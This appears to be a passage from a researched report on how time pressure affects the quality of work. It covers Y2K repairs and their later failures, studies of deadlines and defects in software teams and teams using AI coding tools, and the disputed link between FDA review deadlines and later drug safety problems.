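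The laboratory may have missed the fault because it was rushed. It tested its program within weeks of the deadline, and Chozos says the department was short of staff and had a new head. But the repair took only 37 minutes, and a useful test would not have taken much longer. Staff could have set the date to January 2000, entered records for two women of different ages with the same blood results, and checked that the program calculated different risks for them.

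The fault then went uncorrected until May, which the inquiry blamed on overconfidence after years of successful screening. The Year 2000 test made this worse, because staff treated a colleague's assurance about it as a reason to dismiss an actual wrong result. Time pressure does not explain the delay, since the deadline had passed and the nurses had supplied the evidence that the laboratory's own test had missed.

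### Repairs that ran out

Few experts expected every fault to appear on January 1. According to Route Fifty, the research firm GartnerGroup predicted in 1999 that only about 10% of Year 2000 problems would appear in the first two weeks of January. The firm expected problems to peak in mid-2000 and some to appear as late as 2003.

A few more systems failed around the end of 2000. Neumann lists Norwegian trains that stopped on December 31, 2000, 7-Eleven stores that could not process credit cards from January 1, 2001, and a travel-booking system that credited January 2001 reservations to accounts for January 2000. He does not explain the train failure, but December 31 was the 366th day of the year, and some programs could not handle a 366th day. The same kind of fault had shut down an aluminum plant on the last day of 1996.

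Neumann's own email system is a clearer example of a temporary repair. The fix he received for its two-digit year problem worked through 2000 but failed on January 1, 2001.

Many organizations abroad set their computers' clocks back. The year 1972 has the same weekdays and leap day as 2000, so a computer set to 1972 can keep running with the wrong year. This is an even shallower fix than windowing, because every date the computer prints or sends is wrong unless someone corrects it. The Senate committee believed that most international repairs were clock rollbacks, and warned that organizations would eventually have to replace them with permanent repairs.

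Windowing lasted longer, but a program with a pivot of 20 fails at the start of 2020, which it reads as 1920. Computer Weekly's *Has Y2K windowing been addressed by banks or is Y2.02K a risk?* quotes an anonymous specialist who had worked on several banks' repairs and said that many had used this pivot. The banks had expected to replace the programs within 20 years, but many were still running. The specialist warned that these might calculate negative ages in 2020, the same error that the repairs had prevented in 2000.

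In January 2020, a fault affected 14,000 parking meters in New York, and 95 of 120 trains of one type in Hamburg were still out of service on January 2. Scoop, summarizing a New Scientist article, also reported failures in cash registers and a professional wrestling video game. Neumann's list of the month's failures includes no banks, although a bank could have repaired a fault without telling anyone.

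The New Scientist article blamed a "lazy fix" from 20 years earlier and estimated that 80% of the computers fixed in 1999 had used windowing. O'Gara (2020) quoted the estimate in a passage that gives no source for it. Joho the Blog's *Y2K's 1% solution* (2020) credited it to the article's author, Chris Stokel-Walker, but described it as 80% of all Year 2000 solutions. Lu (2020) repeated it in New Scientist that December, also without a source. All three trace back to New Scientist, so they add no independent evidence for the estimate.

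*Windowing could make Y2K linger* (Dorobek, 1999) reports that Shirley Malia, who chaired the federal government's committee of Year 2000 managers, said windowing appeared in far fewer places than date code did. This seems to conflict with the 80% figure, but Malia was speaking only about the government and gave no percentage, so the figure could still be right for private companies. Even if it is, many of those repairs would not have failed in 2020, because programmers chose different pivot years.

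Dorobek's sources said that windowing was used mostly by organizations that could not overhaul their code or had no time to. ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) similarly called it a Band-Aid for businesses that were still behind. These are opinions rather than counts, but they are the most direct evidence from the Year 2000 work that time pressure led teams to choose shallow fixes. Some agencies managed the risk sensibly. The Department of Agriculture, for example, kept a database of which systems had windowed repairs and when each window would close.

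A failure in 2020 did not necessarily come from an expired 1990s repair, because the software may have been too new to contain one. The wrestling game WWE 2K20, for example, came out in October 2019, so it could have contained such a repair only if it reused much older code.

Splunk, a program for searching computer logs, had a similar fault. On Physics Forums' *The millennium bug*, Thomas noted that the product dated from after 2000 and suggested that its programmers might have used an older code library. A reader of Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* posted what appears to be the pattern Splunk used to recognize years. It accepted two-digit years only if they began with 9, 0 or 1, which covers 1990 to 2019. The correction added those beginning with 2, so the fault will return in 2030 unless someone changes the pattern again.

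The parking meters and cash registers, reportedly in Poland, are better candidates because cities and shops keep such machines for many years. Neumann attributed the failures of the meters and the Hamburg trains to windowing, but his list does not include the dates when their software was written or repaired. A machine's age is also a poor guide to the age of its software, which the owner may have updated. The 2020 failures therefore show that programmers kept using short date ranges, but the failures are weak evidence about the quality of rushed repairs before 2000.

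### Was the work needed?

After 2000 began with few serious failures, some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that the danger had never been great. Those who defended the work often had a stake in it. Thomas had sold Year 2000 services, and the Senate committee had spent almost two years urging organizations to act. But Thomas acknowledged that suppliers and consultants had exaggerated the threat somewhat.

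Tests before 2000 found serious faults. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants forward to December 31, 1999, the security system locked, and nobody could get in or out. A similar test at a Swedish nuclear plant shut down the reactor. These systems would presumably have failed when 2000 arrived if nobody had repaired them. The Medicare claims show that many unrepaired systems did fail, but with limited consequences.

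Experts greatly overestimated how many embedded chips, the small processors inside machines and buildings, would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2% to 3% to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, after more testing, the estimate was 0.001%. Thomas cites a British government figure of about 7 billion embedded systems worldwide in 1996. At the earlier rates, 140 million to 210 million would have failed, and at the later rate about 70,000.

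The rate could be much higher in a particular kind of equipment. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates and 4% of those had a fault. That is roughly three controllers, or 0.4% of the total, but Kraft considered all of them critical because it would have to stop a production line if it could not confirm that the food was properly cooked.

Some people argue that countries that did less work should have suffered more if the danger was real. Thomas quotes figures from the UN-backed center that use telephone lines as a rough measure of how much a country relied on computers:

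| Country | Year 2000 spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | about $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | about $38 |

Italy spent half as much per line as the United States, and Venezuela spent a fifth as much, but neither suffered a disaster. The Senate committee's list for Italy includes failed court computers in Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari that erased its 1999 data, and problems in 20 small towns. For Venezuela, it lists problems with a laboratory analyzer and a temperature monitor at an aluminum plant.

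This is evidence against the worst predictions, but it does not show that the American spending was wasted. Telephone lines are a crude measure, and a country whose offices still kept paper records could go back to them more easily. The committee found that many countries that started late had switched to manual operation or put extra staff on standby. Some had set their clocks back, and others had relied on multinational companies to repair local equipment. Fault reports from abroad were also unreliable.

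Defenders of the work have exaggerated too. Thomas counts 15 nuclear reactors in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States that shut down after the date change. The committee lists minor faults in non-safety systems at seven American plants and in non-critical computers at two Spanish ones, and a loss of 45% of power generation in Ukraine. Most of Thomas's 15 cases were probably smaller faults, not shutdowns.

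Luck also limited the damage. At eight US sites, systems that warn pilots of sudden changes in wind stopped working for up to about two hours, and GAO noted that this could have affected flights in severe weather.

A reader commenting on *Y2K*, a blog post by the Australian economist Quiggin, gave what is probably the most reasonable estimate of what would have happened without the repairs. The reader, who had apparently worked on the repairs, thought Australia's welfare systems would have crashed or failed to pay large numbers of people, but that fixing them would have taken hours or days. That would have justified a large effort, though not the fear of a general collapse.

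The late starters are also one of the better examples of fast work that proved sound. Thomas reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and that experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few cents as automated tools improved, so countries and companies that began late could catch up. By the time they started, others had studied the fault for years and built tools to repair it.

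## Studies of time pressure in software teams

Accounts of Year 2000 failures rarely mention whether the programmers were rushed. Researchers who study software teams can examine the effects of time pressure more directly, by deliberately putting people under pressure or comparing projects with tight and loose schedules. Some have also built models of how haste might cause defects. The models lead to different conclusions about whether a manager who wants better work should loosen or tighten deadlines.

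### A simulated project falls behind

In the late 1980s, Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick described a computer simulation of a software project. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, a 2019 research review by Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, reports that the model was based on interviews and checked by software managers. In the simulation, falling behind schedule puts the team under pressure, which raises the error rate and causes process losses, such as time wasted through poor coordination. The team then has to correct the extra errors, which puts it further behind and adds to the pressure.

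Suppose a team has 100 tasks left and normally has to redo 10% of its work, including some of the work it has already redone. It must do about 111 tasks' worth of work to finish. If pressure raises the share it has to redo to 20%, the total rises to 125, and the team has less time than before.

It is less clear whether the simulated developers also work faster under pressure. Kuutila and colleagues found no link in the model between pressure and the pace of development, but *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) lists productivity among the things that pressure affects.

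Kuutila and colleagues compared 14 models that estimate costs or simulate projects. Eight assume that a compressed schedule increases the total work, and all six that cover quality assume that quality falls. In one, which Rahmandad and Weiss based on interviews, developers under pressure work harder but start to skip code reviews, unit tests and documentation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the models came from interviews with people in the industry and so partly reflect what those people already believed.

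### Why a developer might hide a shortcut

The simulated developers make more mistakes when they hurry, but Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, considered developers who cut corners knowingly. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes one of his examples, a team installing software that a new factory depended on. Running late, the team chose a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, but only after its role was less obvious. The team met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, as expected, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

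Austin's model is a game between developers who each have a deadline. Some deadlines turn out to be impossible to meet without a shortcut. A developer who discovers this has two choices:

- Ask for more time. The work will be good, but the developer may look less deserving of a promotion.
- Take a shortcut. The developer meets the deadline and the manager cannot see the difference, but a failure may later be traced back.

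The software researcher Derek Jones, who summarized the mathematics on a blog, calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the deadlines matter. Suppose a developer who asks for more time pays a penalty of 10 if nobody else is late, but only 2 if a colleague is late too. A shortcut has a 40% chance of discovery and a penalty of 10, so its expected cost is 4. If *p* is the chance that the colleague's deadline is also impossible, and the colleague would ask for more time, the expected cost of asking is:

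10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p*

| Share of deadlines that are impossible | Expected cost of asking for time | Cheaper choice | Tasks with a hidden shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | Shortcut | 10% |
| 30% | 7.6 | Shortcut | 30% |
| 60% | 5.2 | Shortcut | 60% |
| 80% | 3.6 | Ask for time | 0% |

In this example, a manager who adds enough slack to reduce impossible deadlines from 80% to 30% increases hidden shortcuts from none to 30% of tasks. Lateness has become unusual, so people who still face an impossible deadline have more reason to hide that they can't meet it. Further slack reduces the number of shortcuts, but some remain as long as any deadline is impossible.

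Austin therefore advised managers to add time to their estimates when planning the project and to subtract time when setting deadlines for developers. If most developers miss their deadlines, lateness carries little stigma and nobody needs to hide it.

The advice may fail even at 80%. A developer who expects a colleague to take a shortcut will be the only one late, and take the full penalty of 10, by not doing the same, so both may keep hiding their shortcuts. The advice also depends on managers forgiving lateness when it is common, and some do not. Defense Department managers who were afraid to report a Year 2000 completion date later than December 1998 had the incentive that Austin described. A developer quoted in StickyMinds' *Will Tighter Deadlines Improve Software Quality* complained that programmers who spent too long on testing were "slammed" as unproductive, while nobody got a bad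 review for sloppy code.

*Impact of time pressure on software quality* reports the first test of Austin's model in laboratory experiments, of which there were two. Participants took far fewer shortcuts once impossible deadlines became common enough, as Austin had predicted, but the turning point was higher than in his theory. Some people evidently keep hiding problems after it has stopped benefiting them.

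Austin's policy also needs deadlines that people can miss, so a crash program can apply it only to targets before the final date. The early federal target for Year 2000 repairs was a loose example.

### Counting the studies

Kuutila and colleagues screened 5,414 sources and kept 102. They tallied the measured results from company data and experiments, leaving out questionnaires. Seven papers found that time pressure made work more efficient, meaning people finished sooner, used less effort or got more done per hour. Two found that some pressure helped but too much hurt, and two found lower efficiency.

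Nine papers found that quality declined under time pressure, and three found that it improved. Those three are also among the nine, because each measured more than one outcome or kind of pressure. Two of the three improvements and two of the nine declines were not statistically significant. This tally gives small experiments the same weight as large ones, and the reviewers warned that studies finding no effect are less likely to be published.

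Researchers measured quality in several ways. Those who studied companies usually counted defects or asked whether clients were satisfied. Experimenters counted the defects people found in a review, or the database queries they wrote correctly. These measures can miss latent defects entirely. Nan, Harter and Thomas, for example, counted the defects a company found in its final tests. A rushed team that tests less will find fewer defects and appear to have written better software.

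Some of the company studies point to larger effects. In one study of projects split across several sites, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the highest level of time pressure than at the lowest. The researcher measured pressure by how unevenly work was spread over the months, but that unevenness could also reflect poor planning. In another study, of 1,195 features in one large product, each extra week spent on a feature was associated with a 0.8% lower likelihood that it would fail when combined with the rest.

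The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on the kind of work. At one telecom company, staff named time pressure as the root cause of 40% of defects. The figure was 70% for faulty or inefficient algorithms but only 17% for missing or wrong functions. People explaining their own mistakes may prefer to blame the schedule, but that would not explain the gap between the last two figures. A missing function is also easier to notice than a faulty algorithm.

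### Experiments on hurried work

*Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the more careful experiments. The researchers gave 54 students written requirements for a cash machine and an online shop, and asked them to find defects in the requirements and write test cases from them. Most students did the exercise twice, once with time pressure and once without, which gave 97 observations. To create pressure, the researchers multiplied each student's bonus points by a number that fell with every minute, from 1.8 after five minutes to 0.2 after 85.

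The effect size in the table is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups in units of the typical spread among individuals. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Average result | With pressure | Without pressure | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 | −0.19 |
| Test-case score | 23.61 | 23.50 | 0.02 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 | 0.65 |
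| Test-case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 | 1.28 |

The students under pressure found defects about 37% faster but stopped sooner, so they found about 9% fewer in total. That drop was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for its effect size ran from −0.59 to 0.20, so the true effect could be anything from a medium loss to a small gain. Students who spent longer tended to find more defects. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that the students under pressure found fewer defects only because they spent less time on the task, not because the pressure made them worse at it.

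The researchers recommended moderate pressure for limited periods on well-structured, straightforward tasks. This fits their data, but the pressure they studied was very mild, since the points at stake made up 3.6% of the course total. They also did not record how serious each defect was, so we cannot tell from the defect counts whether the hurried students missed the worst ones.

Experience may change the effect of time pressure. Students with work experience found more defects under pressure (4.8 against 4.2 without it), while those with no work experience found fewer (4.1 against 5.1). The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, but it is plausible because studies of golfers and accountants have found a similar pattern. If it holds, a crash program that hires many newcomers would be adding the people whose work is most likely to suffer under pressure.

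Other experiments had less favorable results. In *Impact of Effort Estimates on Software Project Work*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2001) studied how programmers work when given an estimate that is too low. Mountain Goat Software's *Time Pressure Improves Productivity & Quality…Up to a Point* reports that the estimates were 40% below what they should have been and that defects rose significantly. Mäntylä and colleagues add that the programmers spent less effort and that the sample was only ten. The study is still closer to a crash program than one that offers bonus points, because the programmers had to produce working code in too little time.

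In an experiment by Topi and colleagues, people who had less time to write database queries got fewer right and did not work any faster. The researchers thought the participants had no good way to speed up. A person looking for defects can skim, but a query is either correct or not.

Hurried testers can still be useful in groups. In an earlier experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen, each time-pressured student found fewer defects than an unhurried one, but several together could find 71% more for the same total effort. Someone then has to sort out the duplicate reports. Mäntylä and colleagues later acknowledged that the two groups worked under unequal conditions, so the exact figure is uncertain. The gain also depends on the testers missing different faults. If a fault appears only after two hours of continuous use, ten people testing for half an hour each will all miss it.

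### How much pressure helps

Psychologists have long suspected that performance rises with pressure up to a point and then falls, a pattern known as the Yerkes-Dodson law. Nan, Harter and Thomas looked for it in projects that one technology company had run between 1984 and 1994. They defined pressure as the share of a team's own time estimate that management had cut:

pressure = (team's estimate − shortened schedule) ÷ team's estimate

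Pressure here is the fraction cut from the time a team requested, so a team that asked for 100 days and got 80 would have a pressure of 0.2. Projects took longest when pressure was very low or very high. They were shortest when the requested time was cut by 55%, and took the least total effort when it was cut by 74%. Pressure had no significant effect on quality.

These optimal cuts are hard to take literally. A manager who acted on them would give a team 45 days for work the team expected to take 100. The researchers acknowledged that their sample was small, and the curve for effort appeared with only one of their two statistical methods. The teams may also have padded their estimates, in which case a 55% cut would be less severe than it sounds.

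A later study of projects at a larger company, Nan and Harter's *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (2009), found the U-shaped curve only for budget pressure. Schedule pressure had no significant curved effect, although Kuutila and colleagues note that tighter schedules were associated with shorter projects. Nan and Harter suggested that client involvement might have reduced the benefits. Mountain Goat Software nevertheless presents their curve as a finding about deadlines and tells readers that cutting estimates by up to 20% speeds delivery. The evidence for an optimal level of deadline pressure therefore comes from one small, older data set, and the same researchers failed to confirm it.

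There is better evidence that mild pressure speeds people up, and the type of pressure seems to matter as well as the amount. Some researchers distinguish "challenge" pressure, such as a shared sense that finishing on time is important, from "hindrance" pressure, such as constant switching between tasks or an impossible schedule. Kuutila and colleagues mention the ground crew of Apollo 13, who worked exceptionally well under extreme pressure to bring three astronauts home. In a survey of project teams, too much pressure did no harm where leaders were good at pacing the work and setting interim milestones.

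One large software company alternated several weeks of normal development with a buffer period, when all coding stopped and teams had no assigned tasks, so they could deal with whatever had come up. Teams that used these buffers kept to their schedules better. The buffers were also a form of slack, but they were open and shared by the whole team, so using them carried none of the stigma in Austin's model.

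### Defects near a release

Company records and experiments cover few people, but public code repositories record thousands of changes. Researchers can use them to compare changes made just before a release with earlier ones.

Software changes often introduce faults even without a rush. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 11,910 of 97,347 changes (12.2%) to the Firefox web browser between May 2019 and January 2025 introduced new bugs, despite automated tests and code review. The true share is probably higher because some bugs go undetected. This figure comes from a documented count, unlike the estimates of bad fixes in Year 2000 repairs.

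*Android Code Smells* (2020), the most direct comparison of dates, found that developers were no more likely to introduce "code smells" a day before a release than a week or a month before. Code smells are poor design choices that make a program slower or harder to maintain. They are not defects, however, and releasing a small app may have put developers under little pressure, since they could usually publish an update soon afterward.

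In code review, a second programmer reads a change before the team accepts it. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) examined reviews in Qt, a toolkit for building applications. A directory with two or more changes that reviewers had accepted without discussion had a 42.3% higher probability of defects after release. A lack of discussion can be a sign of a hurried review, but it can also mean that the change was simple. The paper also concludes that review affects later defects only indirectly, so the 42.3% does not measure how many defects more discussion would prevent. There is some reason to suspect haste, because in a survey of 226 people in software companies, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to reviews, more than named any other obstacle.

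In 2011 Mozilla replaced Firefox's long release cycles with much shorter ones, which let researchers compare bugs before and after the change. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) summarizes a study that found no significant increase in bugs after release. Users ran into bugs sooner after starting the program, but developers fixed them faster. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) describes a study of 72,114 Firefox issue reports in which developers resolved issues more quickly under the short cycles but took longer to include the fixes in a release, so the fixes did not necessarily reach users faster.

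Mäntylä and colleagues report that when Mozilla shortened its release cycle, it also hired contractors, ran fewer regression tests and relied less on its large community of volunteer testers. A feature that missed one release could go into the next a few weeks later, so developers had less reason to rush unfinished work. Firefox is good evidence that frequent release dates need not harm quality, but we can't infer much from it about a single date that nobody can miss.

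Developers make an exception for urgent patches and push them into a release that is already close to reaching users. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* warns that these patches upset the balance between new work and quality and could cause failures.

### Teams that use AI coding tools

AI tools could relieve time pressure in software teams by shortening the building stage of a project. How much this helps depends largely on whether the team spends the saved weeks on testing or on writing more code.

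*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 62 people did programming tasks with AI help and 14 without. Those without it felt more rushed, and all ten people who solved everything correctly had used AI. The group without AI was small, but the result suggests that the tools can make a fixed time limit easier to meet.

The time saved seems to come mainly from writing code. In a survey described in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of developers said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks for which they did not, on average, report saving time. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) puts writing code at about a tenth of a developer's day, and argues that AI speeds up this part while adding to slower work such as review and testing.

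The largest recent study of code review supports that argument. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at one large company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They asked what had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI:

| Experience in code review | More often than before | Less often than before |
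|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain the change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |

One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team missed this in review and noticed only after accepting the fix.

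Some of the pressure came from managers' expectations. One developer complained that leaders assumed AI could finish a job in 40 minutes, while review time was "not factored into anything." Most respondents who used AI to help with reviews thought it made them better and faster. Yet they found it no easier to keep up with the volume than respondents who didn't use it, perhaps because people with the most to review were the most likely to try it.

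The survey measured opinions, not defects, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. Developers can also misjudge the effect of their tools. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study in which experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that error is a reason to be cautious about all answers to surveys of this kind, including the worrying ones.

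Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026), in *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, studied AI use under a much harder deadline, a 28-hour programming contest. The four participants they interviewed all wanted to check what the AI produced. One normally asked for small pieces of code that were easy to review but, during the contest, "had to let it write a bigger chunk of code." Another was working in an unfamiliar field and often couldn't tell whether the output was right. More time would have helped the first participant more than the second, who mainly needed expertise.

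### Rarer faults and slower feedback

The students in Mäntylä and colleagues' experiment each found four or five defects in about an hour. People who test safety systems may look for months for a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses, and working faster under mild pressure would help them a little. In the earlier example, a shorter test schedule cut the chance of catching such a fault from 95% to 63%. If testers under pressure worked 37% faster, as the students did, they could run about 1,370 trials instead of 1,000. That would raise the chance to 75%, which makes up for less than half of the drop. Working faster would not shorten a test that has to run for a fixed time, such as a week of continuous operation.

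Rare faults are also hard to study. Suppose one change in 1,000 contains a serious latent defect and haste doubles the rate. Researchers who compared 1,000 rushed changes with 1,000 unrushed ones would expect to find two such defects among the rushed changes and one among the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Studies that find no effect on ordinary bugs therefore provide little evidence about the faults that matter most in safety work.

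Slow feedback makes hidden shortcuts more tempting. In the simplified version of Austin's game, a shortcut had a 40% chance of discovery and an expected loss of 4. If the fault is so rare that the chance of discovery is only 10%, the expected loss falls to 1. Asking for more time always means a loss of at least 2, so developers will take the shortcut however the manager sets the deadlines. Independent reviewers can change this by finding shortcuts early, provided they have enough time themselves. If they catch 90% of shortcuts, the expected loss from taking one rises to 9, and a developer with an honest colleague does better to ask for more time if more than one in eight deadlines is impossible to meet.

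## Drug and vaccine approvals against the clock

Software defects that are rare, serious and slow to appear are hard to study. The medical equivalent is a dangerous side effect that reviewers missed, and drug regulators keep better records of these. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medicine. It approves dozens of new ones in a typical year, some just before a deadline and some well away from one. Doctors then prescribe these drugs for years, and the FDA adds warnings or has a drug withdrawn if serious harm emerges.

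### The review clock

Before 1992 the FDA had, in practice, no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and companies and patient groups complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA would work to deadlines that ran from the date a company submitted its application.

*Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) reports that the FDA's target for 1997 was to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months. It had six months for priority applications, which are for drugs that offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. A 1997 law shortened the standard limit to ten months, phased in by 2002. The fee program lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, so the FDA risked losing the money that paid its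 staff if it missed its targets. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that critics thought the law made the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulated.

Review deadlines give the FDA a reason to decide by a set date rather than to work quickly in general. The agency has a strong reason to finish within weeks in the eleventh month of a 12-month review, but much less reason to hurry in the thirteenth, when the application is already late. The law never requires the FDA to approve a drug it doubts, because a rejection or a letter asking for more data also counts as a decision.

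These rules allow a comparison that the Year 2000 repairs and the Mars missions did not. The FDA makes hundreds of similar decisions, some near the deadline and some not, and records later safety problems in the same way for all of them. Congress also changed how long the agency had for each review partway through, so researchers can check whether the agency's behavior changed too. The main weakness is that nobody assigned drugs to the two groups at random.

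### How approvals moved with the deadline

In 2012 Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analyzed the review times of 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how readily the FDA approved drugs that were still waiting, relative to a baseline of 1. These are their estimates for standard applications:

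| Month of review | Under the 12-month deadline | Under the 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When the deadline moved from 12 months to ten, the peak in approvals moved too. The drugs themselves are unlikely to explain this shift, so the deadline almost certainly caused the bunching. The pattern is less clear under the ten-month deadline, when approvals were nearly as common in the thirteenth month as in the tenth. Approvals of priority drugs peaked in the sixth month but stayed fairly common in the seventh and ninth.

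A deadline effect includes both the bunching of decisions near the deadline and a change in their quality, which review times can't show.

### Safety problems after approval

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, had already looked for that change with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, they compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at any other time. They looked for three later events:

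- The manufacturer withdrew the drug for safety reasons.
- The FDA added a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.
- The manufacturer stopped selling one or more forms of the drug, such as a particular tablet.

Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14% were later withdrawn or received a new black-box warning, compared with 3% of the others. Discontinuing a tablet is only indirect evidence of a safety problem, because a company may also drop one that few doctors prescribe.

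The FDA disputed the figures almost immediately. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce them. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the FDA's drug center, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times would be a small and unusual group.

FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues described the errors in a letter to the journal, which also published Carpenter's reply. Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA had also missed many. He released his data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures, which cover 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15% later had serious safety problems, compared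 with 5% of 226 others. The revised relative risk was three, down from almost five.

Those percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If corrected approval dates moved three of the 13 into the other group, the difference would no longer be statistically significant, so the two sides argued over individual dates and warnings.

The corrected data do not support Throckmorton's objection as he put it, since only 28% of the drugs were in the near-deadline group. He may have been thinking of decisions rather than approvals. The FDA often meets its deadline by asking a company for more data, then approves the drug months later after another round of review. Some drugs in the "other" group therefore had more evidence behind them, which may account for part of their better record. It cannot be the whole explanation if drugs approved very early also did better, because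 they had no second round. In a 2007 paper, Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues found that near-deadline drugs differed substantially from both the early and the late ones.

### The 2012 follow-up

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the safety comparison with 337 drugs. The table shows their results next to the original ones from 2008. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of the event were three times as high for drugs approved near the deadline, which for rare events is close to three times the risk. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and those for 2012 were calculated from the published standard errors.

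| Later event | Odds ratio, 2008 | Odds ratio, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| A form of the drug discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

The links with withdrawals and warnings remained statistically significant, but the link with discontinued forms did not. The researchers reported that this last link held for standard drugs but not for priority ones, though they said they had no prior reason to expect the difference. They also found about 1.7 times as many safety alerts for drugs approved near the deadline. Because withdrawals are so rare, the intervals for them are very wide, ranging from a modest increase to a thirtyfold one.

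Drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier to begin with, which could also explain the link. Carpenter and colleagues therefore adjusted for priority status, the disease the drug treated, and the number of earlier drugs for that disease, reasoning that the FDA knows less about the first treatment of its kind. They also adjusted for each company's number of previous approvals, in case established firms had an easier relationship with the FDA, and matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. The link varied somewhat from test to test, but none produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

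In their most informative supplementary test, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before the law existed. If drugs that take five or six months to review were simply riskier, those approved before 1992 should have had as many problems. The researchers report that the comparison supported their main finding, though better detection of side effects in later decades could also have contributed to the result.

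Some researchers suspect that deadlines do their damage in the last stage of review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label. A drug can be safe enough to sell and still harm people because its label gives too high a dose or omits an interaction with another drug. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process." Testing is rushed in much the same way when a software project runs late.

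The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the link. Outside experts on the FDA's advisory committees often discuss labels, and the FDA consulted them less often after the deadlines were introduced, but it had many other reasons to change its practice over two decades. Within the deadline era, near-deadline drugs were less likely to go before a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

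### Replies and other data

FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli did not accept the new analysis either. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they wrote that it contained several clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the link). After cleaning the data and including those variables, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship.

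In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (2017), FDA researchers Schick, Miller and colleagues used the agency's internal records to study 219 drugs that companies had submitted since November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. Neither the size of the clinical trials nor the timing of the review predicted a later withdrawal or black-box warning. The study measured timing by how close the approval came to the FDA's target date, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation.

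The FDA was assessing its own work, but it also had the best records of the dates. A more serious limit is that only 11 of the 219 drugs were withdrawn. If 28% of the drugs were approved near the deadline, as in Carpenter's corrected data, and such approvals tripled the risk, about six of the 11 withdrawals would fall in that group instead of three. A standard statistical test would miss that difference more often than not. The 30 black-box warnings are more informative, because a tripled risk would put about 16 of them in the near-deadline group instead of eight or nine, which a study of this size would probably detect. The FDA's result is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect on warnings after 1997, but weak evidence about withdrawals.

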